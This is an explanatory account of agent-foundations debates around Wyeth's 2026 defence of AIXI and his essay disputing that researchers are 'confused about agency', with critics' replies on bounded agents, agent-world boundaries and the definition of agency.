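Wyeth disagrees with the many researchers in agent foundations who conclude that nobody yet has the right concepts. In his defence of AIXI in March 2026, he argued that the model with a boundary had turned out to fit AI development fairly well. Pretraining on large bodies of text produces a predictor that people can query but can't read reliably, much like AIXI's universal mixture, and later training does use rewards. Self-improvement has looked more like faster software engineering than a program rewriting itself, so the obstacle from Löb's theorem hasn't mattered in the way theorists expected. He concedes that training on rewards yields behaviour without an explicit plan that anyone could inspect, and that AIXI may therefore suggest that designers have more access to a system than they do.

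*responses to all criticisms of aixi* raises the possibility that the embedded view has no clean mathematical decision theory to replace AIXI. A reader replied that the defence underrates AIXI's uncomputability. Computable approximations avoid this problem, but researchers must then prove separate theorems to carry results from one approximation to another.

A month before that defence, Wyeth criticised the slogan "we are confused about agency" in an essay of the same name. Researchers around MIRI often use the slogan to argue for delaying AI until certain mathematics is done. Wyeth thought it about 65% likely that the slogan misdescribes the state of knowledge. He argued that statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts, and that agency may resemble biological life, which has some general principles and a great many mechanisms. He preferred to name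 specific gaps, such as what it means for a system to reliably allow people to correct it. He made an exception for Kosoy and her colleague Alexander Appel, who work directly on the general question and, he thought, should continue.

One critic replied that expected utility maximisation is a paradigm with anomalies, and compared it to physics before Einstein, when physicists had useful equations about space and time but deeply misunderstood both. Wyeth answered that the paradigm works well for ideal agents, and that he sees no reason to expect an elegant theory of limited ones. Another commenter thought a theory of limited agents should become the ideal theory as the limits are removed. Wyeth agreed, but pointed out that this constrains such a theory and doesn't show that one exists.

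A third critic accepted the comparison with biology but used it to argue the opposite, noting that biologists before Darwin also had an extensive literature, and that those of 1900 knew nothing of the networks through which genes regulate one another. This is a fair reply to the argument from the size of the literature, because a field can publish a great deal while everyone in it lacks an important concept. The same critic doubted that researchers could study trust or correction in isolation, because a mind that modifies itself may discard whatever they have studied. Wyeth thought it a strategic mistake to try to work out what a mind is when the goal is to understand trust.

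One participant in the discussion argued that people are confused because physics contains no boundary between agent and world, only descriptions that draw one. Another answered that a chair standing on a floor is a separate object in a measurable sense, since the bonds within it are far stronger than those between it and the floor. Likewise, far more information flows within each of two brains than between them. Such a boundary is real but leaky, and AIXI's formula assumes a stricter one.

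Wyeth treats agents as a loose cluster of things that learn and plan. Given a list of examples, he counted a nematode worm, an ant swarm, the company Amazon and AIXI as agents but not evolution, and he found the label only sometimes useful for the United Kingdom. His questioner objected that AI safety loses a great deal without a rigorous definition. Wyeth replied that this is true only of safety plans that depend on such a definition, and that he mostly doesn't favour those plans.
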